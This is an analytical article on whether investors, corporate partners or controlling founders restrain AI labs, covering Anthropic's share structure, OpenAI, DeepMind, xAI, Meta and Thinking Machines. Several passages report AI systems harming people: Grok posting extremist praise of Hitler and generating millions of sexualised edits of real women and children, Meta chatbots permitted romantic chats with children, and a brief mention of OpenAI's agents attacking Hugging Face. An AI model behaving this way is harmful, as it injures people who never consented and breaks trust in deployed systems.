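Microsoft also doesn't seem to have publicly criticised Altman or called for a change of management at OpenAI since 2024, and it has few formal means of forcing one. California's conditions require OpenAI to get the non-profit's approval, with limited exceptions, before creating new shares that carry a vote on directors. If Microsoft wanted Altman to leave, it would have to persuade the non-profit's board or put commercial pressure on OpenAI.

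Microsoft is not known to have stopped or delayed anything at OpenAI on safety grounds since 2024. But private pressure would leave little trace, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it may appear. For example, Nadella and Scott's objections to possible directors in November 2023 became public only through Musk's lawsuit, more than two years later.

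## Have Amazon and Google restrained the labs they fund?

Amazon and Google are not publicly known to have stopped or changed any decision at Anthropic on safety grounds. Together they own more than a quarter of the company, but their shares carry no vote. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, formal power has belonged to its seven founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

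Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected one of Anthropic's seven directors, Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under earlier versions of the company's charter, matters listed in a secret agreement needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. So a venture investor had some formal influence, while Amazon and Google, which had invested far more, had none. The founders and holders of ordinary shares now fill that seat together.

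### Five classes of shares

The cover of Anthropic's prospectus sets out the powers of each class of stock. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, such as a merger.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and most other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
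| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Founder LLC has a single Class F share, and each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it. Any four of them can decide a general vote (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A holders' vote (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

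The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the general votes, Financial Express reported. If all seven vote together, they have about 61%. Yet they own only about 13% of the company's value between them, slightly less than Amazon does.

The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but must first consult the chief executive and the directors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so most of its influence depends on whom it appoints to the board.

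Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on specified protections, so it probably exists to give staff a say before anyone changes a few important rules. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in November 2023 and influenced the board by threatening to resign.

### Removing the chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself. It can only elect and remove directors, who can then dismiss him, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Dismissing him takes four votes on a full board of seven, and the trust can choose four of the directors.

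In October the trust had filled only three of its four seats. If those three directors had wanted to remove Amodei and the other three had not, the board would have tied. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties, according to loops. It would be odd for him to save his own job that way, but the trust could avoid the problem by filling the fourth seat, and it could also replace a director who refused to act.

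If Amodei were dismissed, he would lose his job but not necessarily his votes. Holders of Class F and Class A shares elect him as a director, so the founders could keep him on the board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". If Amodei lost his membership, the remaining founders would still control 50.1% of the general votes. Their special share starts to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain.

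Amazon and Google would have no vote at any stage. They could call the directors, publicly support one side, or offer jobs to Amodei and his colleagues, as Microsoft did with Altman. But there is no sign that either has a licence to Anthropic's technology like the one that made Microsoft's offer persuasive.

### Rejecting a merger

Suppose a company offers to buy Anthropic for $120 a share, above the listing price of $83. Under Delaware law, the directors must approve a merger agreement before the stockholders can vote on it. The four directors chosen by the trust could reject the offer then. If they approved it, the founders could still reject it with their Class F share.

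At $120 a share, Amazon's 1.92 billion shares would be worth about $71 billion more than at the listing price, but Amazon couldn't make either group accept. It could sell its own shares to the bidder, but even a bidder that bought every share the founders don't hold would have only about 44% of the general votes and couldn't elect any directors.

The two vetoes also limit each other. If the founders wanted to sell Anthropic to Google, they could win the stockholder vote, but they would need at least one director chosen by the trust to support the sale. This protects well against a founder who wants to cash out, provided that the trust chooses directors willing to disagree with him.

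### Changing the trust's powers

The trust's critics have mostly worried that stockholders could change its rules. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped Anthropic design the trust, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend those rules without the trustees' consent. They described this power as a failsafe against the trustees. The required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

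Anthropic didn't publish the size of that majority. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the trust might therefore be powerless. His complaint was fair, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the threshold was closer to 60%, which might let a few large investors overrule the trustees, or 95%, which would let the trust survive with very little investor support.

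The charter that loops examined in October has no provision letting other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes of stock. So the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust together. This confirms that the override is real, but it changes the criticism, because the people best placed to use it are the ones the trust is supposed to supervise. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the other founders and the staff might respond with a formal vote to take away the trust's powers, much as OpenAI's staff challenged their board with a letter.

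The trust is much better protected from Amazon and Google. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that their shares would not count towards the supermajority. If Amazon sold all its shares to outsiders, the buyers would get only about 10% of the general votes.

Amazon and Google could together block a charter amendment that harmed the rights of their Class N shares. Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on such amendments, and each company appears to have about a third of the class. They couldn't use this vote to stop a reckless model release or save the trust.

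Amazon and Google may also be able to go to court, though neither is known to have tried. Morley and colleagues wrote that stockholders who have owned enough of Anthropic for long enough can enforce the trust's terms, and Amazon and Google are among the most likely to qualify. Delaware also lets substantial stockholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to weigh its public purpose. A partner that thought Anthropic was neglecting safety could try either route, although judges usually give directors a lot of freedom.

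### Anthropic's reasons and investors' objections

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before the listing. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the new supervoting shares were meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. Anthropic's stated reason for the shares is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

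The filing gives examples of decisions that ordinary shareholders might have opposed. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. It also chose not to develop image and video generators, so that it could use the computing power for its research and safety priorities. The first decision is a good example of giving up revenue for caution. The second is weaker evidence, because a company short of computing power might make the same choice for commercial reasons.

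Morley and colleagues add that AI companies do not yet face the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies. If so, a company that wants to be careful has to keep its own investors from weakening its caution. Anthropic's seven founders also share control, so one founder's bad judgment is less dangerous than it would be if a single founder controlled the company.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. When their special share expires, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, KSL reported. A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors. Even if someone who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission obtained the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow provisions on the company's public purpose.

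Investors give up a lot in return. Anthropic warns that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests", and that Class A holders cannot decide a general vote "regardless of how they vote". According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the founders keep 50.1% of the vote even if they sell shares or the company issues more stock. Most large US companies have moved away from three-year terms for directors because annual elections make directors more responsive to shareholders.

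Family ties are another reasonable concern. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Because the trust can elect most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from the usual rule that only independent directors may choose board nominees. Anthropic is using the exemption to put her on the committee that chooses them. The trust still chooses four directors, and every member of the audit and compensation committees is independent, according to Financial Express.

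The founders have promised to give 80% of their shares to charity, which should make them less likely to sacrifice safety for money. But it would leave them with only about 2.6% of the company's value, so they would bear very little of the financial cost of a bad decision. They might lose their special votes if they sold too many shares, though giving shares away doesn't always mean giving up the votes. Dario Amodei, for example, can still vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving.

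In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) also compares Anthropic with the New York Times. The Times is the closer precedent for Anthropic's trust because the family that controls the newspaper elects most of its directors through a separate class of shares. But the family owns part of the Times and can lose money, while Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. The trustees are therefore less tempted by profit, and investors have less reason to expect them to care about it.

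Giving Amazon and Google votes would be one way to address these objections, which are about who controls the founders. Whether it would also make Anthropic safer depends on how the two companies act when safety and revenue conflict.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's largest known conflict of that kind began in early 2026. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. On 26 February Amodei refused to drop the exceptions.

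The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's statement would have made them choose between the Pentagon and a lab they had invested billions in.

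The formal designation in early March was narrower, and all three companies said they would keep selling Claude for work unconnected with the department. Their responses otherwise differed.

| Company | Sales of Claude | Support in court | Pressure for a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Continued outside defence work | No known brief in its own name | Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the dispute with Amodei |
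| Google | Continued outside defence work | No known brief in its own name | None known |
| Microsoft | Continued outside defence work | Filed a brief supporting Anthropic | Its brief asked the court to allow time for a negotiated solution |

Microsoft did the most to support Anthropic. After Anthropic sued on 9 March, Microsoft asked the court to suspend the designation, partly because suppliers would have to change their military products at short notice. It also agreed with Anthropic that AI should not carry out mass domestic surveillance or start a war without human control. This is among the best evidence that a corporate partner can protect a lab's safety commitments. Microsoft supported the founders rather than restraining them, at some risk to its relations with an important customer.

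Trade groups whose members include Amazon and Google also supported Anthropic in court. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, did too, but in a personal capacity.

We know less about what Amazon wanted. Reuters reported in March that some of Anthropic's investors were trying to calm the dispute and that Amodei had talked to Jassy, but it did not establish what Jassy asked for. Jassy may have encouraged Amodei, urged him to compromise, or asked how the dispute would affect Amazon. Anthropic kept both exceptions, so if Jassy pressed Amodei to drop them, he failed.

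The partners had good commercial reasons to want a settlement. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The partners also had reasons to resist the designation, because a government that could ban one supplier over a contract dispute could later ban another. Continuing to sell Claude protected their own revenue as well as Anthropic's, so it is weak evidence that they agreed with Anthropic's limits.

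A federal judge in California suspended the designation in late March. On 27 August the court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic separately challenged a related order in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it.

The partners were meanwhile competing for the same customer. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several others to use their AI on classified networks. A partner that sells its own services to the military could gain business when the lab it funds refuses a contract. That weakens its reason to help the lab, though it means Microsoft deserves more credit for its brief.

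Amazon and Google did not stop Amodei from limiting a democratic government's use of Claude, and they had no formal power to do so. Critics of his decision could say that the companies should have restrained him, while supporters could say that they helped him by continuing to sell Claude.

### A weaker pledge and several pauses

In the same week, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the risks of a new model. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could leave less careful developers in the lead.

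This was a good opportunity for a partner to object, since the change affected Anthropic's main public promise about dangerous models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not known to have done so. They may have agreed with Anthropic's argument, which is not unreasonable. They also had a financial reason to welcome a policy that made a long pause less likely.

Two months later, Amazon and Google agreed to invest billions more in Anthropic. They could have asked it to restore the pledge or accept an outside review before each major release. The conditions later made public were about revenue and computing capacity. The companies may have set safety conditions privately, but a partner trying to reassure customers and regulators would have had good reason to announce them.

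No partner is known to have requested or complained about Anthropic's pauses in training and testing later that year, either. Their silence is slightly to their credit, because a delay can reduce the revenue their investments depend on. But the pauses were short, and Anthropic was still growing quickly.

Amazon also invests in OpenAI, but it doesn't seem to have made any public demand about OpenAI's safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face.

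### What Google did when it owned the whole lab

Google has restrained founders much more clearly at DeepMind, the London lab it bought in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in 2010. As part of the sale, they got Google to promise to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google never published the board's membership.

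The founders soon wanted stronger protection. For several years they negotiated with Google for a separate legal structure, arguing that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. One of their ideas was a type of company, often used by British charities, that has members rather than shareholders, so nobody can buy control of it or take its profits as dividends.

Google ended the talks in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that DeepMind's leaders had told staff in April that the talks were over. It also reported that a group made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. The founders had no vote or consent right they could use to resist. They could have resigned, but Google would have kept the technology, the computers and most of the staff's contracts.

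Google had reasonable grounds to refuse. It had bought DeepMind and funded years of losses, and in 2019 its parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Few companies would keep funding a lab after giving up control of it. An independent board might also have made serious mistakes, as OpenAI's did two years later when it dismissed Altman with little preparation.

But when Google overruled the founders, it also blocked a proposed check on itself. The founders wanted an outside body to have authority over powerful AI, and Google kept that authority for its own executives. The founders were not asking to release a dangerous product or avoid the law. By the test of power, reason and record, Google clearly had the power and used it, but it could have refused even a very good proposal just to protect its investment.

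An owner can use the same power to prevent harm, as Google may have done when it refused to release the chatbot built by Character.AI's future founders. Google's stake in Anthropic gives it no comparable right to block Claude's release.

Google's later decisions about military work showed how much control the DeepMind founders had lost. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis, who by then ran Google's combined AI research unit, publicly defended the change. Many DeepMind employees had already asked Google to end its military contracts, but neither they nor an independent board could force it to. In 2026 Anthropic could insist on its two limits on military use even though Google owned part of the company, while Google decided how the Pentagon could use DeepMind's models.

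## What happens in labs that a founder controls?

Part of the case for corporate partners is that even a weak check may be better than having a founder whom nobody can overrule. OpenAI nearly became a founder-controlled lab in 2017, two years before Microsoft invested. Elon Musk controls xAI today, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta.

### Musk's bid for OpenAI

In early 2017, OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Musk was by far their largest donor. Greg Brockman's notes, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk's surprise that he was supplying 70% of the cash. He gave at least $38 million in total, according to Fortune (2026).

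That August, an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others it was time for the next step. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, he asked for enough board seats to have "initial control" of a new for-profit company. He also wanted to be its chief executive. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with the lab, wrote that he seemed fairly firm about owning 50% to 60% of it.

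Musk said his control would be temporary. Under his proposal of 13 September, he would appoint four directors and the holders of ordinary shares would elect three. The board would then grow to 12 or 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the votes. But each new member needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could keep the board at seven. Musk's four directors could have blocked new members, and so kept their majority, for as long as he liked.

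Ilya Sutskever and Brockman turned Musk down a week later, telling him the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said they could always leave, but they replied that a company close to AGI would matter much more than any individual. They admitted that they had nearly accepted because they were thinking about financial returns two or three years away. They credited Altman with standing his ground, but told him in the same email that they couldn't fully trust his judgment. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

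OpenAI chose these emails to defend itself in a lawsuit, but other evidence supports its account. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the same message from the court case. According to Piedmont Exedra, Sutskever testified in 2026 that Musk had insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes an email in which Zilis warned Musk that the others wanted an "ironclad agreement" against any one person controlling AGI. According to Bloomberg, Altman testified that Musk suggested passing control to his children when the founders discussed who would succeed him.

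Musk next proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI, which would have immediately given the lab a billion-dollar budget. The staff didn't want to work at Tesla, and Musk left OpenAI in February 2018.

Musk's co-founders stopped him, not a corporate partner, since Microsoft first invested in 2019. They did so even though he was their main source of money. They could refuse because OpenAI was a non-profit that he didn't own, and the new company needed their agreement. OpenAI also wasn't about to run out of money. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that it had enough for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively.

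OpenAI needed much more money to keep up with Google, and Satya Nadella testified that nobody else was willing to fund it, GeekWire reported. Without Microsoft, OpenAI might have gone back to Musk or remained a small research group. Microsoft wanted a licence and a share of the profits, and never asked for a majority of the board. This is one of the better arguments for corporate partners, because outside money lets founders say no to the richest person among them and still build what they want.

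The argument applies to any funder that doesn't demand control, though few venture funds would have invested that much in 2019. It is also strongest before anyone has gained control. In 2023 Sutskever and three other directors tried to remove Altman, whose judgment Sutskever had doubted in 2017. Microsoft's support helped Altman return.

### Musk's power at xAI and SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024. The change attracted little attention for more than a year. Musk had sued OpenAI earlier in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission.

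xAI took over the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Musk 82.3% of the votes if the underwriters bought all the extra shares they were entitled to. They did, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and the company raised about $85.7 billion. An association of pension funds and other large investors puts Musk's share of the votes at 88.4%, in Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The company's own figure is probably right.

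Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each. Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any Class B share exists. On a board of nine, that would be five directors. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive, and he owns most of the class, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

Musk can even vote SpaceX shares he hasn't earned. *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* (2026) explains that the company has awarded him 1.3 billion restricted shares, which already carry votes. He will keep a billion of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars.

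Like Anthropic, SpaceX counts as a controlled company under stock-exchange rules, so it doesn't need a mostly independent board or fully independent pay and nominations committees. The company said it would use some of these exemptions. It has added at least one independent director, the venture capitalist Roelof Botha, who also joined the audit committee, according to Reuters' *Space Exploration Technologies* (2026). Botha, who once worked at PayPal, which Musk co-founded, can ask difficult questions about xAI, but Musk has the power to replace him.

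### Limits on lawsuits

Shareholders who can't vote a founder out may still be able to sue him. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, for example because they approved a deal that enriched the founder. SpaceX allows this only if the shareholders bringing the suit own at least 3% of the company, a stake worth about $53 billion at the listing price. They must also prove something as serious as fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Shareholders also need 3% of the voting shares to put most proposals to a vote.

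SpaceX also bans class actions, in which many investors sue together. Suppose someone bought 100 shares at $135, and the price fell to $100 when investors learned that the prospectus had hidden a serious problem at xAI. They would have lost $3,500, much less than a securities lawsuit costs. A class action makes such a case affordable by combining thousands of small losses. The threat of one gave Anthropic and its underwriters a good reason to describe its models' break-ins accurately, but SpaceX faces much less of a threat if its ban survives in court.

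Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) explains that investors must first take claims to a specialised Texas court, and go to arbitration, a private hearing, only if another court rules that the Texas court isn't the right place. The ban on class actions applies wherever a claim is heard, so it could matter more than the arbitration clause. But it may not survive, because courts have rarely considered such a ban outside an arbitration agreement. The 3% rule for derivative suits looks safer, since a federal court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company.

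Large investors complained before the listing. The Texas Lawbook describes a letter of 13 May from the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and from California's public pension fund. Among other things, they objected to Musk's permanent extra votes, the restrictions on removing him and the limits on lawsuits. The Council of Institutional Investors asked for one vote per share, or at least an end to the extra votes within seven years. SpaceX listed without making these changes, and investors still bought the shares.

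### A backer run by the same founder

xAI hasn't needed an outside partner as much as OpenAI and Anthropic have, because Musk's other companies can fund it. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that SpaceX would invest $2 billion in xAI, and Tesla agreed to invest about the same amount in January 2026. SpaceX now bears the lab's losses directly. It had a net loss of $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its AI business has lost money since it began, but it also has rockets and satellites to sell. So a founder can provide some of the stability that supporters expect from a partner.

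Tesla has invested in xAI and offers Grok in its cars, as a corporate partner might. But Musk runs both companies, so if xAI needed Tesla's permission, he would be the one giving it. SpaceX warns that its interests may conflict with those of Musk's other companies, and its charter allows him to compete with it.

There is less evidence so far that the merger has brought legal and compliance discipline. SpaceX told investors in June that it had not finished giving xAI the controls and procedures appropriate for a larger company.

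### Grok's failures

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised stricter reviews. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and explained that it had instructed Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, some of which were extremist. The instructions were active for about 16 hours before xAI removed them.

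This was a failure of ordinary product testing, only two months after xAI had promised to do better. Public anger was probably enough to make the company remove the instructions so quickly. A Turkish court also ordered a block on some of Grok's posts, and a Polish minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. No investor is known to have made a public demand. Microsoft delayed its sale of Grok 4 and added its own safeguards, but these protected only customers who bought Grok through Microsoft.

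The next failure hurt people who had never chosen to use Grok. In late December 2025, X users started asking it to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or even less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

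On 9 January 2026, X first responded by limiting image generation on the site to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters could still get some sexualised images from Grok weeks later.

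The timing suggests that governments forced the change. xAI's investors are not known to have asked for it. On 6 January, when the images were already notorious, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors including Nvidia and Cisco. These investors had probably agreed to invest before the scandal, but Nvidia also supplied the chips that xAI needed, so it was in a good position to complain.

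Apple and Google had another kind of leverage because they distribute the X and Grok apps. Three US senators asked them to remove both apps. Neither company did, though they may have pressed Musk privately.

CNN reported that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. If that's right, xAI's safety staff had to persuade the one person nobody could overrule. A board that could dismiss him might not have acted faster than the regulators, but the staff could have appealed to it.

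### Meta and child safety

According to Meta's 2025 proxy statement, Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, though he owns only about 13% of the company. Shareholders repeatedly proposed that Meta set targets for reducing harm to children and publish its progress every year. Meta's board opposed the proposals, and they failed. Even with three-quarters of the votes Zuckerberg didn't control, a proposal would have received only 29% of the total.

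In August 2026, two years after some of these votes, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The states had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children. FBC News' *Meta agrees to pay $18 billion to settle US lawsuits* (2026) reported that the agreement ended a trial in which four of the states were expected to seek almost $200 billion. The agreement also lets courts enforce limits on how Meta treats teenage users.

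The $18 billion in payments will be easier for Meta to bear than the total might imply. Meta will spread them over ten years, and about $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. The remaining $12.7 billion comes to about $1.3 billion a year, or less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta, so his share of the full $18 billion would be about $2.3 billion.

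The Straits Times cites the settlement as an example of the risk a founder takes by ignoring investors. Adopting the proposals might have alerted Meta in time, but reporting on harm doesn't necessarily reduce it. The proposals might also have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes against them, since shareholders at companies without a controlling founder reject most proposals of this kind.

Zuckerberg has made similar decisions about AI. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. In January 2026 Reuters reported New Mexico's allegation that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff. Meta said the state's choice of evidence was misleading.

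A controlling founder can still accept a delay. In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. A delay can cost a lot of revenue, and he didn't need investors' approval for it. But he mentioned it while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. Labs with corporate partners can accept delays too, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some of their work that summer.

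### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. It raised about $2 billion from investors that included the chip makers Nvidia and AMD. The Information reported that Murati's vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors together, so a strategic investor could not outvote her even with the support of every other director.

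Murati's votes protect her from investors, but they can't stop her staff from leaving. In January 2026 two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI, and there are conflicting accounts of why. Nvidia still announced a further investment two months later, along with a large supply of chips. Even a founder who controls every vote may have to listen to employees, as OpenAI's directors had to after they dismissed Altman.

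### Can founder control protect safety?

A founder with enough votes can delay a dangerous model, refuse a profitable contract or spend more on testing, even if every investor objects. Anthropic defends its founders' extra votes partly on these grounds. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, similarly promised to insulate its work from "short-term commercial pressures" and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

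This is a serious argument, and the DeepMind founders' failure to win independence from Google supports it.

But extra votes protect a founder's decisions whether they are cautious or reckless, so the argument depends on choosing the right founder, which is difficult. Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years before 2017, and he wanted OpenAI partly because he feared what Google would do. Anyone choosing a founder by stated concern for safety might well have chosen him. Even Sutskever and Brockman, who had worked with him for almost two years, nearly gave him control.

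A large financial stake isn't enough to make a founder careful either. Musk's shares and options amount to nearly half of SpaceX's stock, though he may never earn some of them, while Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta. If bearing the losses were enough, Musk should have been much more careful than Zuckerberg. The women in the photographs Grok edited suffered a harm that no shareholder had to bear.

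Founders also change, and eventually die. Musk's extra votes have no expiry date, so his remark about his children is worth taking seriously. A seven-year limit on those votes would let other shareholders reconsider them. Dividing control among several founders, as Anthropic does, is another safeguard, though a group that has worked together for years may share the same blind spots.

### The labs compared

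| Lab | Founder control | Partner's or owner's power | Documented restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None through votes; the non-profit appoints the directors | Microsoft has a large stake and a licence, but appoints no directors | Co-founders refused Musk control in 2017; the board dismissed Altman in 2023 but gave way; state attorneys general changed the restructuring in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Seven founders share 50.1% of general votes; a trust can elect most directors | Amazon and Google supply money, computing power and sales, but have only minimal voting rights, where the law requires them | No known case of a partner stopping a decision; the lab has paused some of its own work |
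| Google DeepMind | None | Google owns it | Google refused the founders an independent structure in 2021 |
| xAI | Musk has 82.3% of SpaceX's votes | Nvidia supplies chips and has invested | Governments forced limits on image editing in 2026; Microsoft added safeguards for its own customers |
| Meta's AI unit | Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes | No corporate partner with comparable influence | States obtained limits on Meta's social networks in 2026; Zuckerberg delayed a Muse model |
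| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati reportedly can outvote the board | Nvidia supplies chips and has invested | None known |

At three of the six labs, the clearest restraint comes from public authorities, and very little of it comes from corporate partners. However, private pressure from a partner would be harder to see than a government investigation or settlement.

The labs also have different products. xAI and Meta run social networks that many children use, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and doesn't make an image generator. Grok could produce millions of sexualised pictures partly because it could edit photographs and post them on X. A more cautious founder might have prevented this, but it also might not have happened if xAI had a different product.

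Founder control and corporate partnership can overlap. xAI, which its founder controls, has taken money from its chip supplier. Google is one of Anthropic's two largest partners, and its own founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have about half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. If Google ever restrained Anthropic's founders, it would do so under Page and Brin's control.

Counting accidents would not settle the question either. OpenAI has an established partner and no controlling founder, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face. A better test would compare one lab before and after a founder gained or lost control, with the same products and staff. DeepMind comes closest, but its founders gave up ownership in 2014, when it had almost nothing to sell and was under no pressure to release a frontier model.
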